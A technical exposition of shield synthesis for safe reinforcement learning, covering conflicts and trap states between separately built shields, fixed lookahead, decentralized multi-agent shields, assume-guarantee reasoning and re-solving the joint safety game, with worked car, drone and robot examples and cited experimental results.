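### Why a check at run time comes too late

The simplest safeguard is to compute the common set at every step and raise an alarm when it is empty. With maximally permissive shields, the alarm can go off only in a conflict state, where no controller can still guarantee all the properties. To prevent the failure, the controller had to act before the play left the joint winning region, when the common set was not empty and so there was no alarm.

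The common set may not even shrink beforehand. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall at speed 8, well inside the joint winning region, and accelerates to 10. From the next state on, it brakes as hard as the comfort shield allows.

| Distance | Speed | Next speeds both shields allow | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | in the joint winning region |
| 20 | 10 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | trap |
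| 12 | 8 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | trap |
| 6 | 6 | 4, 5 | trap |
| 2 | 4 | none | conflict |

In the first state, only a next speed of 10 is a mistake. At 9, the car would have had 21 metres left and needed just over 16. The second state also has five common speeds, but all of them lead to failure, so a monitor that only counts common speeds would not detect a difference.

Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) simulate a late repair of this kind in *On the Degree of Safety*. A vehicle with limited acceleration has to stay inside a corridor, and its safety filter uses barrier functions that depend only on position. When the filter first had no solution, they raised its gain from 4 to 8. The filter then found solutions again for a while, but the vehicle still left the corridor. It also left when it braked fully from the start, because it had started too fast for its distance from the edge. To get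 a region that the vehicle can stay in, they subtract the braking distance $v^2/(2u_{\max})$ from the distance to the edge, where $v$ is the speed towards that edge and $u_{\max}$ is the strongest possible braking. With $u_{\max} = 2$ and $v = 2k$, the braking distance is $k^2$. The car's $k(k-1)$ is slightly lower because the car slows down at the start of each step, before it moves.

More training does not help once the play has left the joint winning region. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) stays safe forever with probability 1 if it starts outside the largest safe set that can be kept.

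Some safety proofs assume that the system never reaches a state that is not yet unsafe but has no allowed action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls such states "stuck". Its proof assumes that the shielded controller can never reach one from the initial state, because the paper cannot otherwise bound the probability of reaching one. When shields are built separately, this assumption itself needs to be proved.

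### Looking ahead a fixed number of steps

A shield with a lookahead of $n$ steps allows an action only if the agent is then guaranteed common actions for at least $n$ more steps. With a lookahead of three, it would still let the car accelerate to 10 in the example above, because the car can then brake for three steps before it reaches the conflict. One step later, at 20 metres, no action meets this condition. The shield now detects the conflict three steps in advance, but the car can no longer avoid it.

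A lookahead of four would have rejected the acceleration, but it fails at a higher speed. A car at speed $2k$ that is exactly $k(k-1)$ metres from the wall can brake for $k-2$ steps before it reaches a conflict. A lookahead of $n$ steps therefore accepts a trap at speed $2(n+2)$. For $n = 4$, the trap occurs at speed 12, 30 metres from the wall, and for $n = 15$, it occurs at speed 34, 272 metres from the wall.

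If the car has a top speed of $2K$, a lookahead of $K-1$ steps is enough, since no trap lasts longer than $K-2$ steps. Any finite model has some sufficient lookahead, but the designer has to know its length. The general way to find it is to run the backward computation on the joint game, which removes the traps anyway. A shorter lookahead can also work if every plan has to end in a backup manoeuvre known to be safe.

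Experiments with single shields show that looking a few steps ahead can prevent some violations, but not those that occur long after the action that causes them. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for Atari video games and built a shield that uses the game's emulator to try every possible sequence of actions for a few steps. A lookahead of three steps fixed every violated property that they had classed as simple. In Assault, for example, the player can always avoid overheating the gun by not firing the next shot. In Bowling, however, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the bad throw. Searching that far ahead by brute force is infeasible, since 18 possible actions per step give 5,832 sequences of length three and more than $10^{18}$ of length 15.

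*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) explains that an agent that starts in a safe state can end up in an unsafe one if the violation comes more steps after its cause than the shield looks ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a robot that looks two squares ahead. The robot avoids a nearby vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat.

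Some shields solve the safety game for only a limited number of steps, as in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). This keeps the game small enough to solve while the agents are running, but Brorholt and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee permanent safety. Probabilistic shields can have a similar problem. According to Heck and colleagues, shields that judge the risk of each step locally do not guarantee any safety overall.

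### How reward leads an agent into traps

A learning agent uses reward to choose among the actions its shields allow. Suppose the car starts at rest 50 metres from the wall and its reward is the distance it covers in each step. An agent that considers only the current step's reward always picks the highest speed both shields allow. After four steps it is 30 metres away at speed 8. An agent choosing at random would make the fatal choice there, accelerating to 10, one time in five, but this agent makes it every time. It then accelerates to 12 and reaches a conflict at 8 metres. The drone has a similar incentive if the valley is shorter than the detour.

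An agent that plans further ahead can learn to avoid traps if deadlocks reduce its reward during training, for example by ending the episode. But it has to run into some deadlocks to learn this, and the shield was meant partly to prevent such failures during training. Designers who trust the shields may also leave crashes out of the reward. If the software then resolves each conflict with some default action and carries on, the agent has no reason to change its route.

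These arguments rest on the two examples, and the experimental evidence is indirect. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study agents with a limit on their expected total cost. They prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the limit, then every best policy within the limit has an expected cost exactly equal to it. If the expected cost were lower, the agent could gain reward by mixing in a little of a more rewarding, more costly policy and still stay within the limit. This supports the idea that reward pushes agents to the edge of what is allowed, but a limit on expected cost is different from a list of allowed actions, and the theorem does not cover conflict states.

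In simulations by Cano and colleagues, vehicles whose shields left out the limits on acceleration and jerk drove faster and so tended to finish sooner. Their driving policy favoured forward motion and a target speed, much like the car's reward. Giacobbe and colleagues tested agents from five learning algorithms without shields and found that all of them violated 24 of the 43 properties, including the one about the overheating gun. High-scoring agents evidently do not learn even simple safety rules on their own. None of these experiments measured how often reward leads an agent with several shields into a conflict.

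### Unkeepable properties, strict shields and wrong models

A dead end can be a trap, or it can come from a property that is impossible to keep even alone, and the repair depends on the cause. In the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, each car is supposed to keep a distance between 0 and 200 metres from the car ahead. A car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it has no control over its distance to the car in front. No shield for this property exists without an assumption about the car behind. Engineers learn of this problem during synthesis, when the algorithm fails to produce a shield, whereas with a trap every synthesis succeeds.

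A dead end can also arise because a shield is stricter than necessary, as with the two tank shields that conflicted at 50 litres. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction for barrier functions, calling a failure intrinsic if the available inputs cannot keep the system in the safe set, and representational if they can but the chosen function or gain leaves the filter without a solution. In one of their examples, doubling the gain repairs a representational failure without changing the safe set or the inputs. They recommend testing the set first, since no choice of function or gain can repair an intrinsic failure. For several shields, the set to test is the intersection of the winning regions. A trap in that intersection is an intrinsic failure, even though each winning region passes the test separately.

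The third possibility is that the model is wrong. If it omits an outcome that can happen, the system may reach a dead end from a state in the model's joint winning region. Carr and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees depend on how complete its model is. Their shields do not need exact probabilities, but the model must contain the right set of possible transitions. An engineer can look for this error by checking whether each step in a deadlock's log is among the outcomes in $T(s,a)$. If any step is not, the model needs correcting. If they all are and the shields are maximally permissive, the log contains a last state in the joint winning region, and a joint shield would have blocked the action taken there.

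A model can also contain outcomes that never happen. If air traffic control keeps other aircraft out of the valley, the squeeze is impossible and the valley is a trap only in the model. A joint shield computed from that model would send the drone on a safe but unnecessary detour every time.

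## Shields that belong to different agents

All the shields so far have filtered the same action. In a team of robots, each robot has its own motors, and its shield controls only those. A joint action is then a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with one entry per agent. The local shield $\sigma_i$ of agent $i$ allows every joint action whose entry $a_i$ lies in $\sigma_i(s)$, whatever the others do, so the joint actions that all the local shields allow form a product:

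$$\sigma_1(s) \times \dots \times \sigma_n(s)$$

A product of non-empty sets is never empty, so if every local shield exists, the shields are compatible and conflict states cannot occur.

The agents can still endanger each other. Synthesis may fail for one agent because it cannot keep its property against everything the others might do. Or synthesis may succeed only because it relies on an assumption about the other agents that their shields do not enforce. In the second case, each agent's set of allowed actions stays non-empty until the crash, so a monitor that checks for empty sets does not detect the problem.

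### Two robots at a crossing

Two robots stand at a crossing. At each step, each robot can go or wait, and they collide if both go. The joint shield allows the other three action pairs: (go, wait), (wait, go) and (wait, wait).

No two independent local shields can allow all three safe pairs. Robot 1's shield would have to allow "go" to permit the first pair, and robot 2's shield would have to allow it to permit the second. Both robots could then go at once. At best, local shields can let one robot choose freely and make the other wait, which rules out one safe pair. The loss grows with the number of robots. If at most one of $n$ robots may go, the joint shield allows $n+1$ joint actions, but local shields can allow only two.

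One robot therefore needs precedence, and if the robots cannot communicate, the designers have to decide in advance which one has it. Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, compares this to drivers at a stop sign, who all know the rule for who goes first. If the robots share a clock, precedence can alternate, for example with robot 1 having it in even steps and robot 2 in odd ones.

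Suppose two teams compute shields for two robots without any agreement, and each robot can either go or wait. If each team treats the other robot as part of the environment, "go" is unsafe for both, because the other robot might go too. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a version of this example to show that such cautious shields allow only (wait, wait), even if the team's reward is highest when one robot goes. If each team instead assumes that the other robot will wait, both shields allow "go". Each shield is correct under its assumption, but the robots can collide because neither shield makes its own robot wait.

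A team can make the optimistic assumption by accident when it reduces the full state to what its own robot observes. A robot's position in the crossing then looks safe if it is safe for at least one position of the other robot. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by counting an observation as safe only if every full state that fits it is safe.

The cautious computation at least produces shields here, because waiting is always safe. Suppose instead that the robots meet head-on in a corridor and each has to swerve to its own left or right. They pass if both swerve left or both swerve right, and collide otherwise. The joint shield allows both matching pairs, but neither direction is safe for a robot regardless of what the other does, so no cautious local shield exists. The designers have to pick a convention, such as keeping right.

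### The car platoon

The car platoon of Brorholt and colleagues is a larger case in which cautious local shields do not exist. The cars are numbered from back to front. The environment controls the front car, and once a second each of the remaining cars picks an acceleration of $-2$, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds range from $-10$ to 20 m/s, so the cars can reverse.

Car 1 has no car behind it, so it has a local shield for its distance to car 2. The cars in the middle have no local shield, because the car behind might ram them and leave them unable to move. Letting car 2 observe the gap behind it does not change this.

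Brorholt and colleagues solve this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component proves its property under assumptions that other components guarantee. Car 1's shield guarantees that car 1 never hits car 2. The game for car 2 can therefore leave out every transition in which car 1 hits car 2, and car 2 has a local shield in this smaller game. That shield guarantees that car 2 never hits car 3, and so on up the platoon. In general, the game for agent $i$ includes only the transitions that are possible when agents 1 to $i-1$ satisfy their properties.

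The order of the agents prevents circular arguments. At the crossing, a circular argument would let each robot go at any time because the other has promised not to hit it. In the platoon, car 1's guarantee doesn't depend on any promise, and each later car's guarantee depends only on those of earlier cars.

Local shields take much less time to compute than a joint shield, even for three cars, of which two have shields. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. They then cut the maximum distance from 200 metres to 50, which made the state space much smaller. The joint shield for this reduced problem took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the local shields. For the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds. Because the cars are alike, the researchers reused that shield for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of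 ten.

With these shields, the cars never violated the property in the evaluation. They were also trained to follow closely by minimizing the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds. That sum averaged 71,871 when the cars chose at random among the allowed actions, and was 26,435 with the best trained policy. The best policy without shields lowered it to 16,854, but its cars followed so closely that they risked a crash.

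The chain protects a car only if every car behind it meets its guarantee. If a human drives car 1, or its supplier has installed a shield that allows light contact, car 2's shield is still correct for its model, but the model wrongly assumes that car 1 meets its guarantee.

The guarantees also have to be chosen, which Brorholt and colleagues do by hand and say "is an art". Their second case is a chemical plant with ten connected storage units. No unit may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, may not run dry. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its one outside supplier may not cover the demand. They solved this by requiring that none of the ten units run dry. Units 1 to 3 can meet this stricter requirement without assumptions, units 4 and 5 can meet it by assuming that units 1 to 3 do, and so on. The computation took less than a second.

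Adalat and colleagues remove the need for an order by checking all the promises together. They use the backward computation for safety games, but with the promises added to the property and a different test for keeping a state. A state remains in $W$ only if there are non-empty local sets $R_1, \dots, R_n$ such that

$$T(s,a) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } a \in R_1 \times \dots \times R_n$$

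The promises may then depend on each other, because the computation proves that the agents can keep them all at once. The test keeps every state from which the agents could keep the promises by acting together, since a single safe joint action is already a product. So if agents can identify the state, acting independently takes away some of their freedom of action but rules out no additional states. However, the computation runs on the joint state space, which eliminates most of the savings seen in the platoon.

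In one of the six benchmarks, two helpers hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner passes through. Until the runner reaches its goal, it must always have a way back. A cautious shield would have to keep the runner away from the doors, because a helper might step off a plate. If the helpers promise to stay on their plates until the runner has arrived, the runner's shield can let it through. In three of the benchmarks, including this one, no cautious local shields exist for the chosen safety property. Where they do exist, the promises raised the reward close to what agents received under a joint shield.

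### Shields that belong to areas

A designer can also assign shields to places. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) divides a map into blocks and computes a "factored" shield for each block, which supervises whichever agents are inside. For an agent to cross a border, the shield of the block it is leaving and the shield of the block it is entering must both allow the move. Two shields then act on the same agent's action, so they can conflict.

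Suppose the left shield covers cells 1 to 3 of a corridor and the right shield covers cells 4 to 6. A robot in cell 4 wants to move to cell 3, which another robot occupies. The right shield lets it leave, but the left shield does not let it enter, so the software replaces the move with a default action, "stay". This could cause a new collision if the right shield had already let a third robot into cell 4. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prevent this during synthesis by assuming that any departure might be refused, so the right shield keeps cell 4 free until the robot has left. The method depends on a default action that is safe for both shields, such as staying in place on a grid, and a car at speed has no such action.

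The experiments compared factored shields with a joint shield on four maps with two agents each. Neither kind allowed a collision. With factored shields, the agents needed between 4% and 17% more steps to reach their targets, partly because of delays at the borders. On the MIT map, they also earned only about half as much reward. But the joint shield could not be computed for more than two agents on these maps. In two further environments with four agents, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one environment and 14,419 in the other.

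Melcer notes that this approach requires communication within each area and between neighbouring areas. Brorholt and colleagues add that it saves little computation when many agents interact, because each shield must then handle many agents at once.

### Splitting a joint shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, splits a joint shield into local shields that need no communication. For each state, the algorithm picks one safe joint action and allows each agent its part. It then adds further actions, one agent at a time, accepting each only if every joint action it would make possible is safe.

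At the crossing, the algorithm might start from (wait, wait). It can give robot 1 the option to go, because (go, wait) is safe. It then has to refuse robot 2 the same option, because (go, go) would otherwise become possible. If it had considered robot 2 first, robot 2 would have got the right of way. The paper suggests shuffling the order of the agents from state to state.

The algorithm must also ensure that each local shield can follow the joint shield's internal state without seeing the other agents' actions, so it rejects any action that would make this state ambiguous. Every local set keeps at least the action it started with, so the method always succeeds if a joint shield exists and all agents observe the same safety-relevant information.

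In a grid world where two agents have five actions each, the joint shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions on average and the local shields allowed 22.07. In a second environment, where the agents have momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. The local shields allowed only about 5% and 4% fewer joint actions, but these averages cover all states, and the restrictions are concentrated where the agents are close together. Agents with either kind of shield had no safety violations in the tests and earned similar rewards on most maps. The method still has to solve the joint game to get the joint shield, which took about five minutes for the grid world. Splitting that shield into local shields took less than 30 seconds.

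When agents observe different things, an agent can again be left with no allowed action. An agent that cannot tell two states apart may only take actions that its local shield allows in both. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in state $s_0$ and opposite actions in state $s_1$, and only agent 1 can tell which state they are in. If the designers fix the same action for agent 1 in both states, agent 2 needs one action in $s_0$ and the other in $s_1$, so it has no action that is safe in both. If they fix agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can match it in $s_0$ and choose the opposite action in $s_1$.

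This example comes from *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024). Their method lists all the largest products of local sets in each state (the crossing has two). It then chooses one per state so that no agent is left without an action, using a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The general problem is undecidable, so the method sometimes fails even though suitable shields exist.

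In the tests, agents had to keep moving in the dark and could switch on a flashlight for one step at a time. Choosing the products arbitrarily left some agent without an action, but the SAT solver found working shields. These shields could be very restrictive. On a 6-by-6 grid with a flashlight that took five steps to recharge, the average reward was $-20.6$, compared with 81.6 under a joint shield. Letting each agent remember its previous observation raised the average from $-20.6$ to 56.0.

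### Learned shields and states with no safe action

All these methods need a model. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train local shields from experience instead. For each agent, a neural network gives every action a score $F_i(s,a_i)$ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows the actions that score above 0.5. Training combines the scores into one for the joint action:

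$$F(s,a) = \max\big(D(s,a),\ \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\big)$$

Joint actions that caused a violation should get a value of $F$ near 0. This forces at least one agent's score below the threshold, so that agent's shield blocks its part of the action. The extra term $D$, which is also learned, covers safe joint actions that the local shields have to exclude. At the crossing, it would give a high value to the safe pair that precedence excludes.

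To make sure that no local set is empty, the network divides each agent's scores by that agent's highest score in that state. The best action then always scores 1. But this means the shield allows an action even when every action is unsafe.

For this reason, Melcer and colleagues restrict the method to domains they call deadlock-free, in which every state has a safe joint action. In these domains, an action is safe if it does not immediately cause a violation, so each step of experience shows whether the joint action was safe. This does not hold in domains with momentum. When the braking car accelerates from 8 to 10 at 30 metres from the wall, no violation occurs for several steps, so the fatal action would be labelled safe in the training data. Melcer and colleagues treat deadlock-free domains as a separate problem because they expect to reuse its solution. If a second learned function could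 predict which states have no safe action, every action that leads to such a state could be labelled unsafe in the training data. They leave this to future work.

In experiments with a grid world and a cooking game, unsafe actions per episode fell to zero. The shields learned from violations, so the agents had to cause some first.

### Safe standstill

Two robots with cautious shields at the crossing wait forever. This safe standstill is not a deadlock in the sense used here, because each robot always has an allowed action. A safety game does not detect this lack of progress, since waiting never violates a safety property.

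The designer can find the problem with a separate check that searches, from each state, for a sequence of allowed joint actions that leads to the goal. No such sequence exists at the crossing with cautious shields. One exists when robot 1 has fixed precedence, but robot 2 can still be stuck because robot 1 is free to wait forever, which could happen if it breaks down or has no reason to cross. Alternating the precedence solves this, since robot 2 then gets its turn whatever robot 1 does.

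In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured lack of progress separately from lack of allowed actions. Their agents move towards targets on a small grid and see only nearby cells. The cautious shield allows only joint actions that are safe in every state the system might be in, so agents can often only stay put. The permissive shield chooses a separate set of joint actions for each combination of observations. Because an agent sees only its own observation, its local shield has to intersect the sets for every combination consistent with that observation, and the intersection can be empty. The results below are for a 4-by-4 grid with agents that choose at random among their allowed actions.

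| Agents | Cells visible in each direction | Shield | Collision | No safe action | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The cautious shield has a perfect record on collisions and missing actions, but it almost never lets the agents finish. On a 3-by-3 grid, trained agents with this shield did only slightly better than random ones.

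Agents can also get stuck without a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for collisions, agents on two of their maps learned not to try to reach their targets. In the cooking game of Melcer and colleagues, agents with a large penalty for unsafe actions failed to learn a useful policy. If the allowed sets contain only waiting, the shields are causing the standstill, and the designers have to change the precedence or the promises. If the sets contain a safe way forward that the agents never take, the problem is in the reward or the training.

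## Re-solving the joint game

An engineer can often repair a set of conflicting shields without giving up any of the properties. The agent must avoid the conflict states and the trap states, and the backward computation for safety games finds both if it starts from the actions that all the shields allow.

Suppose that all the shields are maximally permissive and come from the same model. Let $C(s)$ be the set of actions that all of them allow in state $s$. The computation starts with $R_0 = W_1 \cap \dots \cap W_n$ and repeats

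$$R_{i+1} = \{\, s \in R_i : \text{for some } a \in C(s),\ T(s,a) \subseteq R_i \,\}$$

until nothing changes. The first pass deletes exactly the conflict states, because a common action never leads out of the intersection of the winning regions. Each later pass deletes the states in which every common action could lead to a deleted state. In the region $R$ that remains, the new shield allows

$$\sigma_J(s) = \{\, a \in C(s) : T(s,a) \subseteq R \,\}$$

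Cano and colleagues avoid going through all the states in every pass by keeping a list of states that have run out of actions. Their algorithm takes a state off the list and removes every action that could lead to it in one step. If this leaves an earlier state without actions, the algorithm adds that state to the list. It can remove each action from each state only once, so it always finishes.

### Why the result is the joint shield

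Every state in $R$ has an allowed action whose outcomes all lie in $R$. Since $R$ lies inside every winning region, an agent that follows the new shield satisfies all the properties forever. So $R$ is part of the joint winning region $J$.

Conversely, the algorithm never deletes a state of $J$. $J$ lies inside $R_0$. Suppose it also lies inside $R_i$, and take any state $s$ in $J$. Some action $a$ keeps the play inside $J$ whatever the environment does. Because $J$ is part of every winning region, every maximally permissive shield allows $a$, so $a$ is a common action. All its outcomes lie in $J$ and therefore in $R_i$, so the next pass keeps $s$. Therefore $R = J$. The same reasoning shows that $\sigma_J$ allows every action that a correct joint shield could allow, so $\sigma_J$ is the joint shield.

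This second argument fails if a supplier delivers a shield that is stricter than necessary. For example, the two strict shields for the 100-litre tank conflict between 40 and 60 litres whenever the valve is free to move. Below 40 litres they agree only on an open valve, and the environment can then raise the level past 40. Above 60 they agree only on a closed valve, and the environment can then drain the tank below 60. The algorithm therefore deletes every state, even though the maximally permissive shields for this tank never conflict. To avoid this, the engineer can ignore the suppliers' lists of allowed actions and run the computation on the winning regions with all the actions in the model.

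### The drone and the car

For the drone, the intersection of the winning regions contains four states. The algorithm deletes the squeeze first, because the shields have no common action there. It deletes the valley next, because the only action there could lead to the squeeze. From the start, the drone can then no longer enter the valley, but it can still take the detour.

| | start | valley | squeeze | clear |
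|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common actions | valley, detour | continue | none | stay |
| After deleting the squeeze | valley, detour | none | deleted | stay |
| After deleting the valley | detour | deleted | deleted | stay |

The algorithm needs more passes for the car. On the braking run that starts 20 metres from the wall at speed 10, it deletes the four states in reverse order, one per pass, beginning with the conflict at 2 metres. One step before that run, at 30 metres and speed 8, the joint shield blocks the acceleration to 10 but still allows speeds from 6 to 9. With a top speed of 40, the longest trap lasts 18 steps, so the algorithm needs 19 passes to delete all the traps and one more to confirm nothing else changes.

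### What the separate shields save

An engineer could also ignore the separate shields, mark every violation of any property as bad, and solve one game from scratch. For the drone this takes the same work. The two crashes are bad, the same four states remain, and the algorithm deletes the same two. For the 100-litre tank, the separate computations have already deleted every state that must be deleted, and a single pass over the intersection confirms this.

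The saving therefore depends on how much the separate games have already excluded. If all the games use the same states, solving the joint game takes the same amount of computation in the worst case with or without the separate shields, and solving the separate games first adds to the total. Reusing the shields is worthwhile if they already exist or if the separate games are much smaller than the joint one.

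*Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (2016) compares the classical backward algorithm with algorithms that split a game into sub-games and solve those first. On one set of 75 problems, the classical algorithm solved 36, while a compositional algorithm solved all 75 and was much faster. Results were mixed on a larger set of 674 problems, just over half of which split into at least two sub-games, with a median of 21. In one comparison, the classical algorithm solved 106 problems and the three compositional algorithms solved 84, 76 and 93.

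Solving the parts first also lets the engineer find out, before building anything joint, whether any property is impossible to keep on its own. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) uses this order for tasks written in a temporal logic over finite sequences of events. It solves each part separately and combines the results only if every part has a solution. The joint computation then uses only the winning region of each part, which contains all the information it needs.

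Carr and colleagues report that solving parts separately is much faster. For a maze with 101 states, synthesis took 55 seconds in parts and 598 seconds as a whole. For a rover that has to refuel, with 1,201 states, the times were 150 and 816 seconds. However, their method ends with the intersection, so these times do not include a search for conflict and trap states. Their agents cannot observe the full state, so the search would have to cover sets of states the agent might be in. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, which is the reason for splitting the model.

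### The product construction

So far, all the properties have used the same states. Often a property needs some memory of its own, such as the three-second counter for the valve. An automaton supplies this memory. It has a finite set $M_i$ of memory values and a rule that updates the value at every step. A state of the joint game then has the form $(s, m_1, \dots, m_n)$, and the product of all the parts has

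$$|S| \cdot |M_1| \cdots |M_n|$$

states. Five properties with ten memory values each multiply the state space by 100,000.

*Stability in Graphs and Games* (Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues, 2016) gives this construction for permissive strategies with memory, which are called shields here. The combined strategy cannot simply allow the intersection of the separate sets because, in the words of the proof, "this intersection may be empty". The construction therefore also removes every combination of state and memory that can reach an empty intersection, using the same kind of backward computation. The proven bound on its running time grows with the square of the product of the memory sizes.

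The memories can become very large for the properties that Brázdil and colleagues study, which limit an average over a window of time, such as a factory's weekly output. Each window has $W$ steps, and a new one starts every $D$ steps. If the quantity is a single number between 0 and $r$ at each step, the construction uses $W \cdot (rW)^{W/D}$ memory values. For windows of 10 steps and $r = 5$, this gives 500 values if the windows do not overlap, 25,000 if a new window starts every 5 steps, and about $10^{18}$ if one starts at every step. Two properties with a new window every 5 steps would multiply the state space by 625 million. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this growth altogether, since Brázdil and colleagues also prove that even a single property of this type is computationally hard to solve (PSPACE-hard).

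*Towards Neural-Guided Program Synthesis for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) states a similar result for requirements in linear temporal logic, which can require that an event eventually happens or that it never does. Each requirement becomes a safety game with a finite bound $k$. A system can meet all the requirements together exactly when the product of these games has a solution for some $k$.

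The separate shields can save the program from building most of the product. It can leave out $(s, m_1, \dots, m_n)$ whenever any pair $(s, m_i)$ lies outside the winning region for property $i$. If three shields each independently rule out half of their own game, only an eighth of the product remains. The reduction is small when the shields rule out little.

### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

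The memory needed to track different properties sometimes overlaps, which keeps the product much smaller. Cano and colleagues study a vehicle on a grid with limits on speed, acceleration, jerk and further derivatives. The program can calculate speed from the last two positions, acceleration from the last three and jerk from the last four. A window of four positions contains the shorter windows, so the joint game needs only the longest one. The number of possible windows still grows quickly with their length.

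Cano and colleagues solve the limits in order. They first find the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the wall. They then apply the speed limit to windows of two positions, but only those whose last position survived the first step. At the next level, they consider windows of three positions whose last two survived, and so on. The program also starts each level from the actions that the previous level allowed.

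The pruning is exact because every level includes all the earlier requirements. If the vehicle can stay within the limits on position, speed and acceleration from some window, the same strategy keeps it within the limits on position and speed from the shorter window without the oldest position. The program can therefore discard a longer window once a shorter one inside it has failed. Cano and colleagues prove that this produces the same maximally permissive shield as a direct computation on the longest windows.

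The experiment compared the two methods on a simulated car, with a time limit of 60 seconds. The table shows some of the results, including the share of windows the program could discard before starting on the last level.

| Instance | Discarded before last level | All limits at once | Level by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 × 120 grid | 89.7% | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |
| 540 × 120 grid | 89.7% | over 60 s | 24.3 s |
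| 540 × 120 grid, faster car | 0% | over 60 s | over 60 s |
| 20 × 20 grid, first set of limits | 90.0% | 8.1 s | 2.5 s |
| 20 × 20 grid, second set of limits | 58.7% | 5.4 s | 6.5 s |

On the 470 × 120 grid, the method also reduced memory use from about 2,465 to 956 megabytes. The savings come from early limits that rule out a lot. With the second set of limits on the small grid, the program discarded nothing until the last level, and the extra bookkeeping made it slightly slower than the direct method.

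Working in this order prevents conflicts between the levels because the acceleration limit is added to a game that already includes the wall and the speed limit. But the shields are no longer independent. The team responsible for jerk has to wait for the team responsible for acceleration, and changing the speed limit requires recomputing every level above it.

### Strategy templates

Deleting states works for safety properties because an agent that never leaves the winning region satisfies the property. Staying in the winning region is not enough for other requirements, such as that a drone keep returning to its charger. The drone could hover next to the charger forever, always able to reach it, and never charge. Brázdil and colleagues note that no permissive strategy covers exactly the correct strategies for requirements of this kind.

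Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, replace the list of allowed actions with a strategy template, a set of rules about the edges of the game graph (the moves from one state to another). The agent must never take an unsafe edge, and it may take a "co-live" edge only finitely often. A template can also contain "live groups" of edges. If the play keeps returning to a state where an edge from a live group starts, the agent must keep taking edges from that group. For the drone, the moves towards the charger would form live groups.

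A template is conflict-free if every state has an outgoing edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live and, wherever a live group has edges, at least one of them is neither unsafe nor co-live. The agent can then follow the template by ignoring all unsafe and co-live edges and alternating among the rest. Every template the algorithm computes for a single requirement is conflict-free, but a combination of two may not be.

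To repair a conflict, the algorithm finds the conflicted states and adds to every requirement the condition that the play eventually stops visiting them. It then recomputes all the templates inside the intersection of the winning regions and checks for conflicts again. The condition is easy to add because the method uses parity games, in which each state has a number and the agent wins if the largest number that keeps recurring is even. The algorithm gives the conflicted states an odd number at least as large as any other, so the agent loses if it keeps visiting them forever.

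Anand and colleagues tested their tool, PeSTel, on more than 1,400 games, which they made by adding random requirements to games from a synthesis competition. When the requirements arrived one at a time, PeSTel took 91 milliseconds on average, while GenZiel, a solver that handles all the requirements jointly, took 208. GenZiel had to start again with each new requirement, whereas PeSTel could reuse its earlier templates. When all the requirements were available from the start, PeSTel was still faster in 93% of the games, but its average time was longer, 60 milliseconds against GenZiel's 47. PeSTel was slow on games with an empty joint winning region, which GenZiel detected quickly but PeSTel detected only after solving most of the requirements separately.

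The method is incomplete: it can fail to find a solution that exists. In an example from the paper, one requirement allows only finitely many visits to state $b$. The agent can satisfy the other requirement by visiting $b$ infinitely often or by staying in state $a$ forever, and staying in $a$ satisfies both requirements. However, the template for the second requirement covers only the visits to $b$. It requires repeated moves towards $b$, which the template for the first requirement makes co-live. The algorithm treats this as a conflict, rules out staying in $a$ in the long run, and returns an empty winning region, although the agent could win from every state. PeSTel never missed part of the winning region in the benchmarks, so such cases may be rare. Templates for pure safety properties avoid this problem because they are maximally permissive.

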